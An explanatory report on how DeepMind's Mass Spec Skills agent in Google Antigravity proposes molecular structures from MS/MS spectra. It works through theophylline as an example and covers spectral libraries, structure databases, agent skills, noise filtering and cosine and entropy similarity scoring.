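# How the Mass Spec Skills agent in Google Antigravity identifies molecules from MS/MS spectra

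## What a tandem mass spectrum shows and why most go unidentified

Chemists use tandem mass spectrometry to find out which molecules are in samples such as blood, soil, food and plant extracts. An instrument weighs the molecules, breaks them apart and weighs the pieces. The hard part is usually working out afterwards which molecule could have produced those pieces.

On 25 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Mass Spec Skills, a plugin meant to take over much of that work. *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a combination of Google's Gemini models, which supply the chemical reasoning, and mass spectrometry software that chemists already use. The plugin runs inside Google Antigravity, an application where a model works as an agent, planning steps, running programs and acting on the results. The chemist gets a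 proposed structure, with the evidence for it, to accept or reject.

### From sample to peak list

A leaf extract contains thousands of small molecules, so they are first separated by liquid chromatography. A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a packed column, and different molecules come out at different times. As they leave the column, the instrument ionises them, because the electric and magnetic fields in a mass spectrometer can't steer neutral molecules. The usual method is electrospray, which sprays the liquid from a charged needle so that the molecules gain or lose a charged particle.

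Chemists call the resulting ion an adduct. The most common kind is the protonated molecule, which has gained one proton, but the same molecule may gain a sodium ion instead. A molecule of 180.0647 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom) appears at 181.0720 with a proton and at 203.0539 with sodium. The instrument measures m/z, which is mass divided by charge. Small molecules nearly always carry a single charge, so their m/z has the same value as the ion's mass in daltons.

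The next step makes the method "tandem". The instrument scans the ions arriving at that moment, picks one, called the precursor, filters out the rest and drives the precursor into a chamber of gas. *Propagating annotations of molecular networks using in silico fragmentation* gives the example of helium, which collides with the ion and heats it until some of its bonds break. The instrument then records the m/z and signal strength of each charged fragment. It doesn't detect uncharged pieces, which show up only as the difference between the mass of the precursor and the mass of what remains.

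The instrument does all this quickly, without a chemist choosing the targets. *Open access repository-scale propagated nearest neighbor suspect spectral library for untargeted metabolomics* (Bittremieux, Avalon and colleagues, 2023) describes the settings used for a set of brain samples from 514 people. After each full scan, the instrument fragmented the five most abundant ions, then excluded each of them for 30 seconds so that it could fragment weaker ones. Even so, many signals in a sample never get a fragment spectrum. *Evaluation of MassFrontier, MetFrag, MS-FINDER, and SIRIUS for Metabolite Annotation* cites coverage of about 30–60% for current instruments.

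Those that do yield a tandem mass spectrum, or MS/MS spectrum, which is a short table listing the m/z and intensity of each peak. Software commonly divides the intensities by the largest one, so the tallest peak has an intensity of 1. The table doesn't show which atoms a fragment contains or how they were joined.

### An example: the ion at m/z 181.0720

This report uses theophylline, an asthma drug that also occurs in tea, to illustrate the later steps. The example is not a record of the agent at work. Protonated theophylline has an m/z of 181.0720, and its main fragment has an m/z of 124.0505.

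| m/z | Atoms in the ion | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 181.0720 | C7H9N4O2 | precursor (protonated molecule) |
| 124.0505 | C5H6N3O | main fragment |
| 96.0556 | C4H6N3 | smaller fragment |
| 69.0447 | C3H5N2 | smaller fragment |

These values are sums of atomic masses. Measurements from a real instrument would differ in the last decimals and include some noise, and the heights of the fragment peaks would depend on how hard the collisions were. An analyst with an unknown sample would also start without the second and third columns, and filling them in is most of the work.

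Mass tolerance is how closely a measured mass must agree with a calculated one, and chemists give it in parts per million (ppm). At m/z 181.0720, a tolerance of 5 ppm accepts anything from 181.0711 to 181.0729. That range excludes protonated glucose, which contains no nitrogen and appears at 181.0707, only 7.4 ppm away. A tolerance of 10 ppm would include it. Errors of that size do occur in practice. *The critical role that spectral libraries play in capturing the metabolomics community*, a 2022 review by Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein, shows a library match whose precursor lay 11.6 ppm from the calculated value.

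The full scan, taken before fragmentation, also contains isotope peaks. About one carbon atom in a hundred is the heavier carbon-13, so the peak at 181.0720 has a smaller one beside it at 182.0754. Because theophylline has seven carbons, this isotope peak is roughly 8% as tall as the main one. Its height therefore gives a rough count of the carbons, provided the software does not treat it as a second molecule.

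The mass and the isotope peaks together point to a molecular formula, here C7H8N4O2 after subtracting the extra proton. A formula gives the number of atoms of each element but not their arrangement. Theobromine, from cocoa, and paraxanthine, which the body makes from caffeine, have the same formula as theophylline and differ from it only in the positions of two methyl groups. Such molecules are called isomers, and their precursors have exactly the same m/z, so no instrument can distinguish them by m/z alone.

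Software needs a way to write down structures so that it can tell isomers apart. SMILES writes a structure as a line of text in which letters stand for atoms, parentheses for branches and matching digits for the points where a ring closes. Theophylline is `CN1C2=C(C(=O)N(C1=O)C)NC=N2`. Because the same molecule has many valid SMILES, which are awkward to compare, databases also use the InChIKey, a fixed-length code computed from the structure. Its first block, 14 letters long, depends on which atoms bond to which and ignores their arrangement in space, so two mirror-image molecules share it. Theophylline's first block is `ZFXYFBGIUFBOJW`, and theobromine's is different. Researchers often treat two structures as the same when their first blocks match, which is sensible because tandem mass spectrometry mostly cannot distinguish molecules that differ only in spatial arrangement.

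### Libraries of spectra and databases of structures

A chemist can look up an unknown compound in two kinds of collection. A spectral library holds spectra measured from known compounds. The chemist compares the new spectrum with the stored ones and, if one is close enough, identifies the unknown as that compound. A structure database holds molecular structures, mostly without spectra. A search by mass returns every recorded molecule that fits, but the chemist has no peaks to compare and so no obvious way to choose among them.

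The two differ enormously in size. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced in June that the tandem part of its commercial library had been updated and now covers 68,635 substances, 17,000 of them new (*NIST Expands MS Library to Identify Unknown Substances*, Forensic). The announcement's larger total of 382,180 compounds is for a separate library of substances that vaporise easily, which instruments ionise differently. Free collections are smaller. *MassSpecGym* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2024) pooled and cleaned public data to make what was then the largest open set of high-quality labelled spectra, with 231,000 spectra of only 29,000 molecules.

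PubChem, a public structure database, has over 118 million molecules, according to Bushuiev and colleagues. That is about 1,700 structures for every substance in the NIST tandem library. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many of those structures are synthetic compounds that will never appear in a blood sample. Still, a chemist who searches only spectral libraries is searching a very small fraction of known molecules.

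### How many spectra stay without a name

Library searches label about 5% of measured spectra on average and about 10% in human samples, according to 杨's (2026) summary of DeepMind's announcement for the Chinese news site DoNews, *谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具*. The unlabelled remainder is nicknamed "dark matter". Bittremieux and colleagues give the same figures at the start of their 2023 article and credit them to the 2022 review.

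GNPS, a public platform for mass spectrometry data, periodically searches its whole archive against the latest libraries. The review reports that these searches matched 2% of spectra on average in 2014 and 13% in 2022, as the libraries grew. The 5% figure is therefore better read as a rough level than as a constant, and it was already too low for GNPS data in 2022.

Other estimates are similar. Bushuiev and colleagues put the identified share below 10% for typical samples. In the human skin samples of *Functional metabolomics of the human scalp*, a library search identified 2–4% of the signals in each dataset, well under the supposed 10% for human material. A looser search that also accepts relatives of the library compounds raised this to 9–10%, but the looser matches identify a similar molecule rather than the one in the sample. These percentages are not directly comparable because some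 researchers count spectra and others count signals, and they differ in how close a match has to be. Even at 13%, the highest of these figures, about seven in eight spectra remain unidentified.

The unidentified molecules can be the ones a study most needs to identify. *Evaluation of MassFrontier, MetFrag, MS-FINDER, and SIRIUS for Metabolite Annotation* used a dataset of 28 signals that distinguished patients with depressive disorders from healthy people. A search of a commercial spectral library had identified four, only two of them with high similarity scores. Most of the others had been labeled by exact mass alone, which cannot distinguish isomers such as theophylline and theobromine.

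### Known molecules that no library can match

Many unmatched spectra come from molecules that have been in the literature for years but have no reference spectrum. Some come from molecules new to science, which no database search can identify.

This is mostly because adding a compound to a library requires running a pure sample of it through the instrument, and most biological molecules with known structures are not readily available to buy, as Bittremieux and colleagues point out in the 2022 review. Libraries therefore favour compounds that chemical suppliers stock. When researchers analyse human faeces, they get a disproportionate number of matches to medicines and far fewer to the products of gut microbes.

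The same gap exists for plant compounds. In *Multilaboratory Untargeted Mass Spectrometry Metabolomics Collaboration to Identify Bottlenecks*, several teams annotated the same dataset from the medicinal plant ashwagandha (*Withania somnifera*). Automatic matching did poorly because online databases had no MS/MS spectra for many compounds already known to be in the plant. The teams had to add information by hand from published papers, especially for the withanolides, a family of steroid-like molecules typical of the plant.

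A search can miss a compound even when the library contains it. About two thirds of the positive-ion spectra in two large open libraries come from protonated molecules, according to the same 2022 review. If theophylline reached the detector with a sodium ion attached, its precursor would be at 203.0539, and an ordinary search would skip the protonated entry. A different instrument or harder collisions can also change the fragments enough to spoil a match. Conversely, only 22% of the spectra in the GNPS libraries had a counterpart anywhere in the platform's public data in 2022. Adding more reference spectra helps, but many of them will be of compounds that samples rarely contain.

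The share of unmatched spectra that come from recorded molecules is hard to establish, because counting those spectra would mean identifying them first. According to 杨's summary, DeepMind holds that many of the molecules behind unlabelled signals are already in public databases. In a 2023 article, Bittremieux and colleagues start from a slightly different hypothesis, that many unidentified ions are close relatives of known molecules, altered for instance by the metabolism of the host or its microbes. They searched 521 million public spectra for such relatives and collected 87,916. Of the 1,350 mass differences that recurred between these relatives and the known molecules, 852 remain unexplained. The two views are compatible, since an altered molecule may have its own database entry, but the more of these relatives are unrecorded, the fewer a database search can identify.

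Chemists have long searched structure databases for recorded molecules, which they call "known unknowns" because they appear in the literature but are unknown to the person analyzing the sample. LCGC North America's *Identifying "Known Unknowns" in Commercial Products by Mass Spectrometry* (2013) describes how chemists at Eastman Chemical Company searched spectral libraries and what they called "spectra-less" databases for candidate structures. The usual routine has changed little since. If the library search fails, the chemist works out a formula, finds the matching structures in a database and compares each one with the measured fragments.

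Labour has held this back. A single study can produce thousands of spectra, more than manual analysis can keep up with, according to DeepMind's account in EconoTimes' *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier Models at 97% Accuracy* (2026). Mass Spec Skills uses an agent to do the routine work, so it should help most with molecules that have a database entry but no reference spectrum.

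## How Gemini, Antigravity and the skills divide the work

Mass Spec Skills automates the routine that chemists follow when a library search fails. Gemini chooses the steps and interprets the results, Antigravity runs the programs, and the skills provide instructions on which programs to use and how. According to a launch report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *准确率从 4% 暴涨至 97%！谷歌 DeepMind 给 AI 装上“化学外挂”，解锁质谱分析技能* (2026), Google developed the plugin with analytical chemists and built it from open-source community tools.

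### Antigravity

Google launched Antigravity in November 2025 as a tool for programmers. *Antigravity for Science*, GDG AI for Science's outline of a workshop for researchers, describes it as a code editor based on Visual Studio Code, with a built-in agent. Such an agent can open files, write short programs and run commands on the user's computer. Analysing a spectrum takes much the same actions, because most mass spectrometry software reads a file, does a calculation and writes out a result.

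Google now promotes Antigravity to scientists as well. Google's *Gemini for Science* lists plugins, skills, subagents and hooks as add-ons for the agent. A plugin is a package that can install several of the others at once. A subagent is a separate run of the model that takes on part of a task and reports back. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set point, such as when the agent changes a file. IT之家 describes Mass Spec Skills as a set of skills and doesn't mention subagents or hooks.

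IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026) describes how researchers and the agent shared the work in an earlier project, a search for antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria. The researchers set the goal and strategy, while the agent searched several databases, analysed protein structures and summarised the literature. This reduced days of separate searches to one session and produced a candidate that the researchers were still testing in the laboratory in October 2026.

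### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder of files for one kind of task. The only required file is `SKILL.md`, a text file that gives the skill's name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts (small programs) for the agent to run and reference documents for it to consult.

Anthropic devised this format and added it to Claude in October 2025. *Anthropic, Agent Skills 표준을 AAIF에 기증* (2026) reports that the company published it as an open standard that December and gave it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in October 2026. More than 70 platforms now support the format, so a skill written for one agent can often work in another. The standard's maintainers have proposed security guidance for people who write or install skills, but had not settled it by late October. The guidance matters because an installed script runs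 on the user's own machine.

The software company K-Dense publishes mass spectrometry skills that show what such a folder can hold, although DeepMind is not known to use them. K-Dense's *Can an AI Agent Run Your Mass Spec Pipeline?* describes one for pyOpenMS, a toolkit for processing mass spectrometry data. The skill has an instruction file, 16 scripts and six reference documents.

Another skill, K-Dense's *matchms*, covers a Python package that cleans and compares tandem mass spectra. Its instruction file lists the jobs the package suits, such as library searches and peak filtering, and the jobs it should not be used for. The file specifies version 0.33.1 and warns that older tutorials use function names the package has since dropped. A language model may well have learned the package from those tutorials, in which case its code would fail without the warning. So a skill can correct out-of-date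 knowledge even about software the model has already learned.

### How the agent loads a skill and runs a script

At the start of a session the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, usually a few lines. If a request seems to fit a description, the agent opens the full instruction file. It reads the reference documents and runs the scripts only when it needs them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and loading dozens of complete skills would fill that space with irrelevant text.

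The arrangement depends on good descriptions. If a description is vague, the agent may overlook the skill or open the wrong one.

To run a script, Gemini writes a command. For the theophylline ion it might look like this, with an invented script name:

`python find_formulas.py --mz 181.0720 --adduct "[M+H]+" --ppm 5`

The part in quotation marks is the usual notation for a protonated molecule. Antigravity runs the command, and the script produces the formulas. Antigravity then adds whatever text the script prints to the conversation. Gemini reads this text as it would read a message from the user, then decides whether to write another command or an answer.

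Error messages return to Gemini in the same way, so if it has mistyped an option or named a missing file, it can correct the command and try again. The plugin is convenient largely because the chemist doesn't have to learn each program's options.

### Which jobs go to software

According to IT之家, a language model alone can't calculate exact masses, search millions of compounds or simulate bonds breaking, all of which the workflow needs.

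Small arithmetic errors matter when calculating exact masses. The m/z of protonated theophylline is the summed mass of seven carbon, nine hydrogen, four nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, minus one electron. Forgetting the electron gives 181.0726 instead of 181.0720, an error of 3 ppm, which is more than half of a 5 ppm tolerance. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing likely continuations, and can get a digit wrong and leave the error uncorrected. Current models can usually do one such sum correctly if they write out the steps, but an identification may need thousands. A script does those in moments and gives the same result every time.

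A database query returns the recorded structures for a formula, which Gemini can't list in full from memory. Gemini has learned a great deal of chemistry from text and can probably name theophylline and theobromine as molecules with the formula C7H8N4O2, but it doesn't hold a copy of PubChem. If it listed the structures from memory, it might leave out the right one or write a SMILES string with an extra atom.

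Simulated fragmentation involves a lot of repetition. Theophylline has 13 atoms other than hydrogen, joined by 14 bonds. Most of these atoms are in two fused rings, and releasing a piece of a ring means breaking at least two bonds. The 14 bonds form 91 possible pairs. A program can try breaking every pair, calculate the mass of each resulting piece and then do the same for every other candidate structure.

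DeepMind had already divided the work this way in Cheminformatics Skills, a set of tools for drug design. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced them on 3 November. *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that the language model plans the work, explores databases and reasons about the science. Programs such as RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, do the molecular calculations. The similarity is unsurprising, since Zoi Tsangalidou is an author of the announcements for both Cheminformatics Skills and Mass Spec Skills.

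### What is left for Gemini

Gemini's first job is to choose the next step. If no formula fits the assumption that the ion gained a proton, an agent can repeat the search assuming a sodium adduct instead. A conventional pipeline, which runs the same programs in a fixed order, would stop or return nothing.

Gemini also combines evidence that no single program brings together. Suppose two candidates explain the fragments equally well, and the chemist has mentioned that the sample is a tea extract. Gemini can reasonably favour a compound that occurs in tea over a synthetic one, based on a remark that a fragmentation program can't use.

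Gemini can also explain the chemistry behind a mass difference, which gives the chemist a reason to believe the assignment. For example, theophylline's precursor and its main fragment differ by 57.0215 daltons. A script can match this difference to two carbons, three hydrogens, a nitrogen and an oxygen. Gemini can add that those atoms make up methyl isocyanate, a small molecule that breaks away from rings where a nitrogen carrying a methyl group sits next to a carbon double-bonded to oxygen.

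These judgements are harder to check than the calculations. A mass calculator returns the same answer for the same input and settings, but Gemini may choose different steps or weigh the evidence differently from one run to the next. If Gemini picks the wrong adduct, the software will calculate correctly but find formulas for the wrong mass, and the error will affect every later step.

Reliable software also doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction. In the Cheminformatics demonstration, the agent built models to predict how strongly drug molecules act. 박 read their scores from the screenshots: 0.38, 0.26, 0.20 and −0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Each test used only 15 to 17 compounds. The programs presumably ran as intended, but the predictions were weak, and DeepMind presented the resulting designs as hypotheses for laboratory testing.

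### From a request to a report

Users of Mass Spec Skills don't have to set up the underlying programs. According to IT之家, they only need to describe the task in ordinary language and give the instrument's mass tolerance, and the agent links the skills together. A chemist with the theophylline spectrum might write, "Identify this compound. The spectrum is in positive mode and the tolerance is 5 ppm."

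The user has to supply the tolerance because it depends on the instrument and how recently it was calibrated, which the agent can't tell from a list of peaks. The tolerance affects most of the later steps. Setting it too wide lets in wrong formulas, such as that of glucose, but setting it too narrow is worse because it can remove the right formula before anyone has seen it.

If the agent applied the chemist's manual routine to the theophylline spectrum, with a cleaning step at the start, the run would go roughly like this:

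1. A script reads the peaks and removes those that are probably noise.
2. A search program compares the cleaned spectrum with libraries of measured spectra. Theophylline is common enough that this would probably settle the matter, so suppose that the library in use happens not to include it.
3. A script lists the molecular formulas that fit the precursor within 5 ppm, and Gemini selects the plausible ones, including C7H8N4O2.
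4. A database query returns recorded structures with those formulas, among them theophylline, theobromine and paraxanthine.
5. A fragmentation program breaks up each structure on paper, so to speak, and checks which measured peaks the pieces could explain.
6. Gemini compares the candidates, proposes a structure and writes a report.

The agent does not have to follow this order. It could skip the later steps if it finds a strong library match, or go back and reconsider the formula if the candidates are poor.

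The proposed structure is putative, meaning that nobody has yet confirmed it with a reference standard, a pure sample of the compound measured on the same instrument. IT之家 calls the accompanying report auditable, with the full chain of evidence set out for a chemist to review. If a molecule isn't in any database, the agent can still give a likely formula, label the peaks and supply a detailed table of annotations.

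To audit the theophylline result, a chemist would want to see the adduct the agent assumed, the formulas it rejected, the databases it searched and the peaks left unexplained by each leading candidate. The evidence on rejected candidates matters as much as the evidence for theophylline, because another molecule, such as paraxanthine, might fit the spectrum just as well.

It also helps to know which parts of a report come straight from a program and which Gemini wrote, because a model can miscopy a number or describe a result more confidently than the number warrants. The safest check is to compare the important figures with the scripts' output.

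### Running one stage at a time

The chemist can also ask for a single stage. IT之家 gives three examples: removing noise from a spectrum, annotating its peaks and comparing isomers.

Noise removal is useful on its own when the chemist plans to search a library with other software. Peak annotation assigns atoms to each fragment; for theophylline, this would fill in the second column of the earlier peak table. An isomer comparison suits a chemist who has narrowed the answer to, say, theophylline or theobromine and wants to know which peaks, if any, support one over the other.

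Small tasks like these are also a sensible way to try out the plugin, because checking a handful of annotated peaks by hand takes a chemist only a few minutes and is much easier than judging a complete identification.

### The programs and databases

The sources are less specific about the tools that Mass Spec Skills calls than about its workflow. Brunck and colleagues summarise them as "established mass spectrometry tools", and IT之家 mentions mature tools and public chemical databases without naming any. 杨's account is almost word for word the same and adds no independent detail. Neither article reproduces a sample report or explains how Gemini ranks candidates when the programs disagree.

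The table lists tools that do the relevant kinds of work. The first three belong to Antigravity's wider set of science tools, and the last two come from K-Dense's skills. None of them is confirmed to be part of the Mass Spec plugin.

| Tool | What it is | Where an agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| PubChem | public database of chemical structures | Science Skills and Cheminformatics Skills |
| ChEMBL | public database of drug-like molecules and their measured biological effects | Science Skills and Cheminformatics Skills |
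| RDKit | open-source toolkit that reads structures and calculates their properties | Cheminformatics Skills |
| matchms | Python package for cleaning and comparing tandem mass spectra | K-Dense's matchms skill |
| pyOpenMS | Python toolkit for processing mass spectrometry data | K-Dense's pyOpenMS skill |

PubChem is the most likely of these to be involved, though this is an inference. Antigravity's agents can already query it, and it is the largest public collection of the kind the workflow needs. The choice of database matters because the agent can't retrieve a structure that its databases lack, and a very large database adds more wrong candidates to rule out.

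### Earlier releases, access and code

In May 2026, Kohli and Matias announced the first Science Skills for Antigravity, which connect to more than 30 life-science databases and tools (*Gemini for Science*). Cheminformatics Skills followed on 3 November and Mass Spec Skills on 25 November. On 1 December, Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues added Dataset Curator and Citation Checker, which help researchers assemble datasets and verify references (*Google Antigravity*, 2026).

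Mass Spec Skills users have to download the Antigravity application and install the Mass Spec plugin. Companies can sign in with Google Cloud credentials. Google is offering 10,000 researchers six months of its highest usage tier for free, and IT之家 reports that Google will check applicants' eligibility and grant access in stages. The offer covers all of Antigravity and was already open when Cheminformatics Skills came out.

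Laboratories can adapt the skills to their own methods. Google (2026) advises users of the general Science plugin to put modified skills in a personal folder, because updates overwrite changes made inside the plugin's directory. A laboratory could record its instrument's usual tolerance or the adducts it expects in a modified skill, instead of repeating them in every request.

It is less clear whether the plugin's code is public. DeepMind keeps a repository called `google-deepmind/science-skills` under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the contents. When 박 looked on 4 November, the repository had skills for querying PubChem and ChEMBL but not the RDKit-based skills that DeepMind had announced the day before. Mass Spec Skills appeared three weeks later, so this doesn't settle the question, but it shows that DeepMind has announced skills that were not in the repository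 at the time. An AI-generated summary attached to IT之家's article calls Mass Spec Skills open source. The article itself says only that Google built the plugin from open-source tools, which would not oblige Google to publish all of its own instructions and scripts.

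## Cleaning a spectrum and searching libraries of measured spectra

Before working out a structure from scratch, it makes sense to remove noise from the spectrum and check whether someone has already measured the same compound. EconoTimes lists both among the tasks that Mass Spec Skills automate. The examples here mostly follow matchms, the Python package that K-Dense's skill covers. DeepMind may use something else, but most programs for this work follow similar steps.

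### Removing noise

Electronic noise comes from the detector and its circuits, which record small peaks even where no ions arrive. Chemical noise consists of real ions from other substances. An instrument can't isolate a precursor perfectly, so a different molecule with nearly the same m/z often enters the gas-filled collision cell and leaves its fragments in the spectrum.

The simplest filter deletes every peak below a set fraction of the tallest one, often 1%. Software can also delete peaks above the precursor's m/z, because a singly charged ion can't normally produce a fragment heavier than itself. A stricter filter deletes peaks that fit no combination of the precursor's atoms, since they are probably noise. For example, protonated theophylline is C7H9N4O2, so none of its fragments can contain sulfur or an eighth carbon. This filter requires the correct formula, which the analyst may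 not know yet.

Cleaning helps most with dilute compounds, whose fragment peaks are barely taller than the noise. In *Denoising Search doubles the number of metabolite and exposome annotations*, Kong, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested an algorithm that removes both kinds of noise. In tests on 240 metabolites, it allowed confident identification at concentrations 35 times lower on average.

A filter that is too strict deletes real fragments. If theophylline's fragment peak at m/z 69.0447 is only 0.5% as tall as the main peak after gentle collisions, a 1% cutoff removes it. Losing it hardly changes a comparison with theophylline's own library spectrum, but small peaks are sometimes the only ones that differ between isomers.

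Fixed intensity cutoffs can remove more real peaks from dilute samples. *Fast and Scalable Sample Preparation for Integrated Metabolome and Exposome-Wide Association Studies* reports a cutoff of 100,000 intensity units for extracting data. If applied to fragments, a similar cutoff would keep a fragment with an intensity of 400,000 but delete the same fragment from a sample ten times more dilute. Dividing all the intensities by the largest one before applying a relative cutoff avoids this problem. However, if the largest peak is noise, the real peaks' relative intensities will be too low and may fall below the cutoff.

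### Checking the precursor and the adduct

The data file normally records the precursor's m/z and whether the instrument was measuring positive or negative ions, but the adduct is often assumed. Software can catch obvious contradictions, such as a positive-mode spectrum labelled as a molecule that has lost a proton, but it can't always determine whether the molecule gained a proton or a sodium ion.

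Suppose theophylline picked up sodium, but the file labels the ion at 203.0539 as protonated. The software then subtracts a proton and gets a molecular mass of 202.0466 instead of 180.0647. A library search that compares only m/z may still succeed if the library has a spectrum of the sodium adduct. A search restricted to protonated entries will fail, and so will the later formula search. The full scan may reveal the mistake, because the sodium and protonated forms of a molecule always differ by 21.9819. A peak at 181.0720 would suggest that the ion at 203.0539 contains sodium.

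Library records can have the same errors. *Reproducible MS/MS library cleaning pipeline in matchms* (de Jonge, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated way to clean these records. One useful check is to calculate the precursor's m/z from the recorded structure and adduct, then compare it with the recorded m/z. If they disagree, at least one of the recorded structure, adduct and m/z is wrong.

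### Choosing spectra and pairing peaks

Comparing an unknown with every spectrum in a large library wastes time because most of the compounds have the wrong mass. In *Reproducible and scalable annotation of fragmentation spectra using the matchms Galaxy tools*, Hecht, Skoryk and colleagues filter the library by precursor mass, so matchms calculates similarity only for the entries that pass.

The program then pairs peaks in the unknown spectrum with peaks in each remaining library spectrum if their m/z values agree within a tolerance. Each peak can belong to only one pair. The tolerance is often looser for fragments than for precursors. *Fast and Scalable Sample Preparation* used 0.0025 daltons for full scans and 0.01 daltons for fragment spectra. At m/z 124.0505, 0.01 daltons is about 81 ppm, which is wide for a modern high-resolution instrument.

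Some programs sort peaks into bins of fixed width instead. This is fast, but two nearly identical peaks can land on opposite sides of a boundary. With bins 0.01 wide, a peak at 124.0498 and one at 124.0505 fall into different bins, even though they are less than 6 ppm apart.

### Cosine similarity

Most searches score the paired peaks with cosine similarity, according to *Good practices and recommendations for using and benchmarking computational metabolomics metabolite annotation*. The calculation treats each spectrum as a list of intensities, with a zero wherever the other spectrum has a peak and this one does not:

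cosine = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the intensity of peak i in the unknown and bᵢ is its intensity in the library spectrum. Only paired peaks contribute to the numerator, but every peak contributes to the denominator, so unpaired peaks lower the score. A score of 1 means the peaks have the same relative heights, and 0 means the spectra have no peaks in common.

The following example uses theophylline's three fragments with **invented intensities**:

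| Fragment m/z | Unknown | Library | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124.0505 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| 96.0556 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 69.0447 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.0036 |

1. The products add up to 1.0612.
2. The squared intensities of the unknown add up to 1.1312, and the square root of that is 1.0636.
3. The squared intensities of the library spectrum add up to 1.0337, and the square root of that is 1.0167.
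4. The score is 1.0612 / (1.0636 × 1.0167) = **0.98**.

The two smaller peaks differ by about a factor of two but hardly affect the result, because the tallest peak dominates the sum. Many programs therefore take the square root of each intensity first. *A Time-Gated Raman Spectroscopy and Mass Spectrometry Comparative Chemical Analysis of Plasticizers* does this in its version of the cosine score, the type of score it attributes to the NIST library.

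Taking square roots gives more influence to both small fragments and noise. If the unknown also had 20 noise peaks, each 1% as tall as the main fragment, the plain cosine would stay at 0.98, but the square-root version would fall from 0.98 to 0.92. Cleaning the spectra therefore matters more with the square-root version.

### Spectral entropy similarity

Spectral entropy measures how widely the signal is spread across the peaks. The program first scales the intensities so that they add up to 1, then calculates:

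S = −Σ(pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the scaled intensity of peak i. A spectrum with one peak has an entropy of 0, and the value rises as the signal spreads over more peaks.

To compare spectra A and B, the program averages them into a combined spectrum AB:

entropy similarity = 1 − (2S_AB − S_A − S_B) / ln 4

Combining two identical spectra changes nothing, so the fraction is 0 and the similarity is 1. If the spectra have no peaks in common, combining them spreads the signal as much as possible and the similarity is 0. The example above scores about 0.98 on this measure too. This calculation leaves out the full method's first step, which boosts the smaller peaks in spectra with low entropy.

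Li and colleagues introduced the entropy score in 2021 and reported that it identified small molecules better than the cosine. Hecht and colleagues note that machine-learning scores such as Spec2Vec and MS2DeepScore have also outperformed the cosine. *Weighting Low-Intensity MS/MS Ions and m/z Frequency for Spectral Library Annotation* describes the simpler formulas as transparent, meaning that a scientist can see which fragments produced a high score. That matters here because a chemist is supposed to check the agent's report.

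### What modified cosine adds

An ordinary search finds the same compound. Modified cosine can also find closely related ones, because it also pairs peaks whose m/z values differ by the same amount as the precursors' m/z values.

Caffeine is theophylline with one more methyl group. Its protonated form appears at m/z 195.0877, 14.0157 above theophylline's. Its main fragment, at m/z 138.0662, is above theophylline's by the same amount because it keeps the extra methyl group. Modified cosine allows for this shift and pairs the two main fragments, while ordinary cosine treats them as unrelated.

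This only works if the search relaxes the precursor filter, which leads to many more comparisons and more chance matches. K-Dense's matchms skill offers both kinds of cosine. NIST's search program has a hybrid search that is also meant for compounds missing from the library.

### MassBank, GNPS and NIST

Anyone can download the whole MassBank collection for free. *MassBank* (Neumann, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reports 119,845 spectra of 18,529 compounds from 53 contributors. About 82% are tandem spectra, and each record states its licence. An automated system checks new records and rechecks old ones. MassBank also accepts some tentatively identified compounds and marks them as tentative. A match to one of these deserves less trust than a match to a pure standard.

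GNPS is also an open resource, though Neumann and colleagues give no total for it. Its libraries include MassBank spectra, as do those of MassBank of North America (MoNA), which is separate from MassBank. Adding up the open libraries would therefore count many spectra more than once, and searching all of them covers fewer additional compounds than their sizes suggest. GNPS and MoNA are easier to contribute to than MassBank, which requires more information with each record.

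The NIST tandem library is larger and costs money. NIST (2026) counts 3.2 million spectra in it, or about 47 per compound, because the institute measures the same compound as different ions and under different conditions. The precursors include 60,178 protonated ions and 26,100 that have lost a proton. According to the catalogue entry from NIST (2026), specialists examine each spectrum and check each structure, and only distributors supply the library. NIST noted in June that many commercial instruments come with it installed, so a laboratory may already have a copy.

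According to Neumann and colleagues, METLIN has spectra of more than 931,000 compounds, over 13 times as many as NIST's tandem library. But the choice of library depends on the sample as well as the library's size. MassBank concentrates on metabolism and environmental chemistry, so it may have a pollutant that a larger library lacks.

The launch coverage doesn't identify any library that the agent searches. An open library would be the easiest to include, whereas searching NIST would require a licensed copy. The choice of library also affects how to interpret DeepMind's accuracy figures. According to EconoTimes, the test spectra came from a collection hosted by MoNA, so an agent able to search that collection might find the test spectra themselves, labeled with the correct molecules.

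### Why a high score can mislead

A high score is weak evidence when it rests on very few peaks. If both spectra contain only the fragment at 124.0505, their cosine is 1, however different the molecules are. *SIMAT*, a paper on software for gas chromatography data, found the usual cosine-type scores inadequate for spectra with so few fragments and combined them with a comparison of peak ratios. Other programs require a minimum number of paired peaks, which prevents some false matches but also rejects simple molecules. A minimum of six would exclude theophylline if its spectrum contained only the precursor and the three fragments used here.

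Precursor ions that survive the collisions can also inflate a score. Suppose the spectra of theophylline and theobromine both have a precursor peak at 181.0720 with an intensity of 1. Theophylline also has a fragment at 124.0505 and theobromine has one at 138.0662, each with an invented intensity of 0.3. The spectra share no fragments, but their cosine is 0.92 with the precursor peak and 0 without it. The search has already used the precursor's mass to choose the library entries, so it is often better to leave that peak out of the score.

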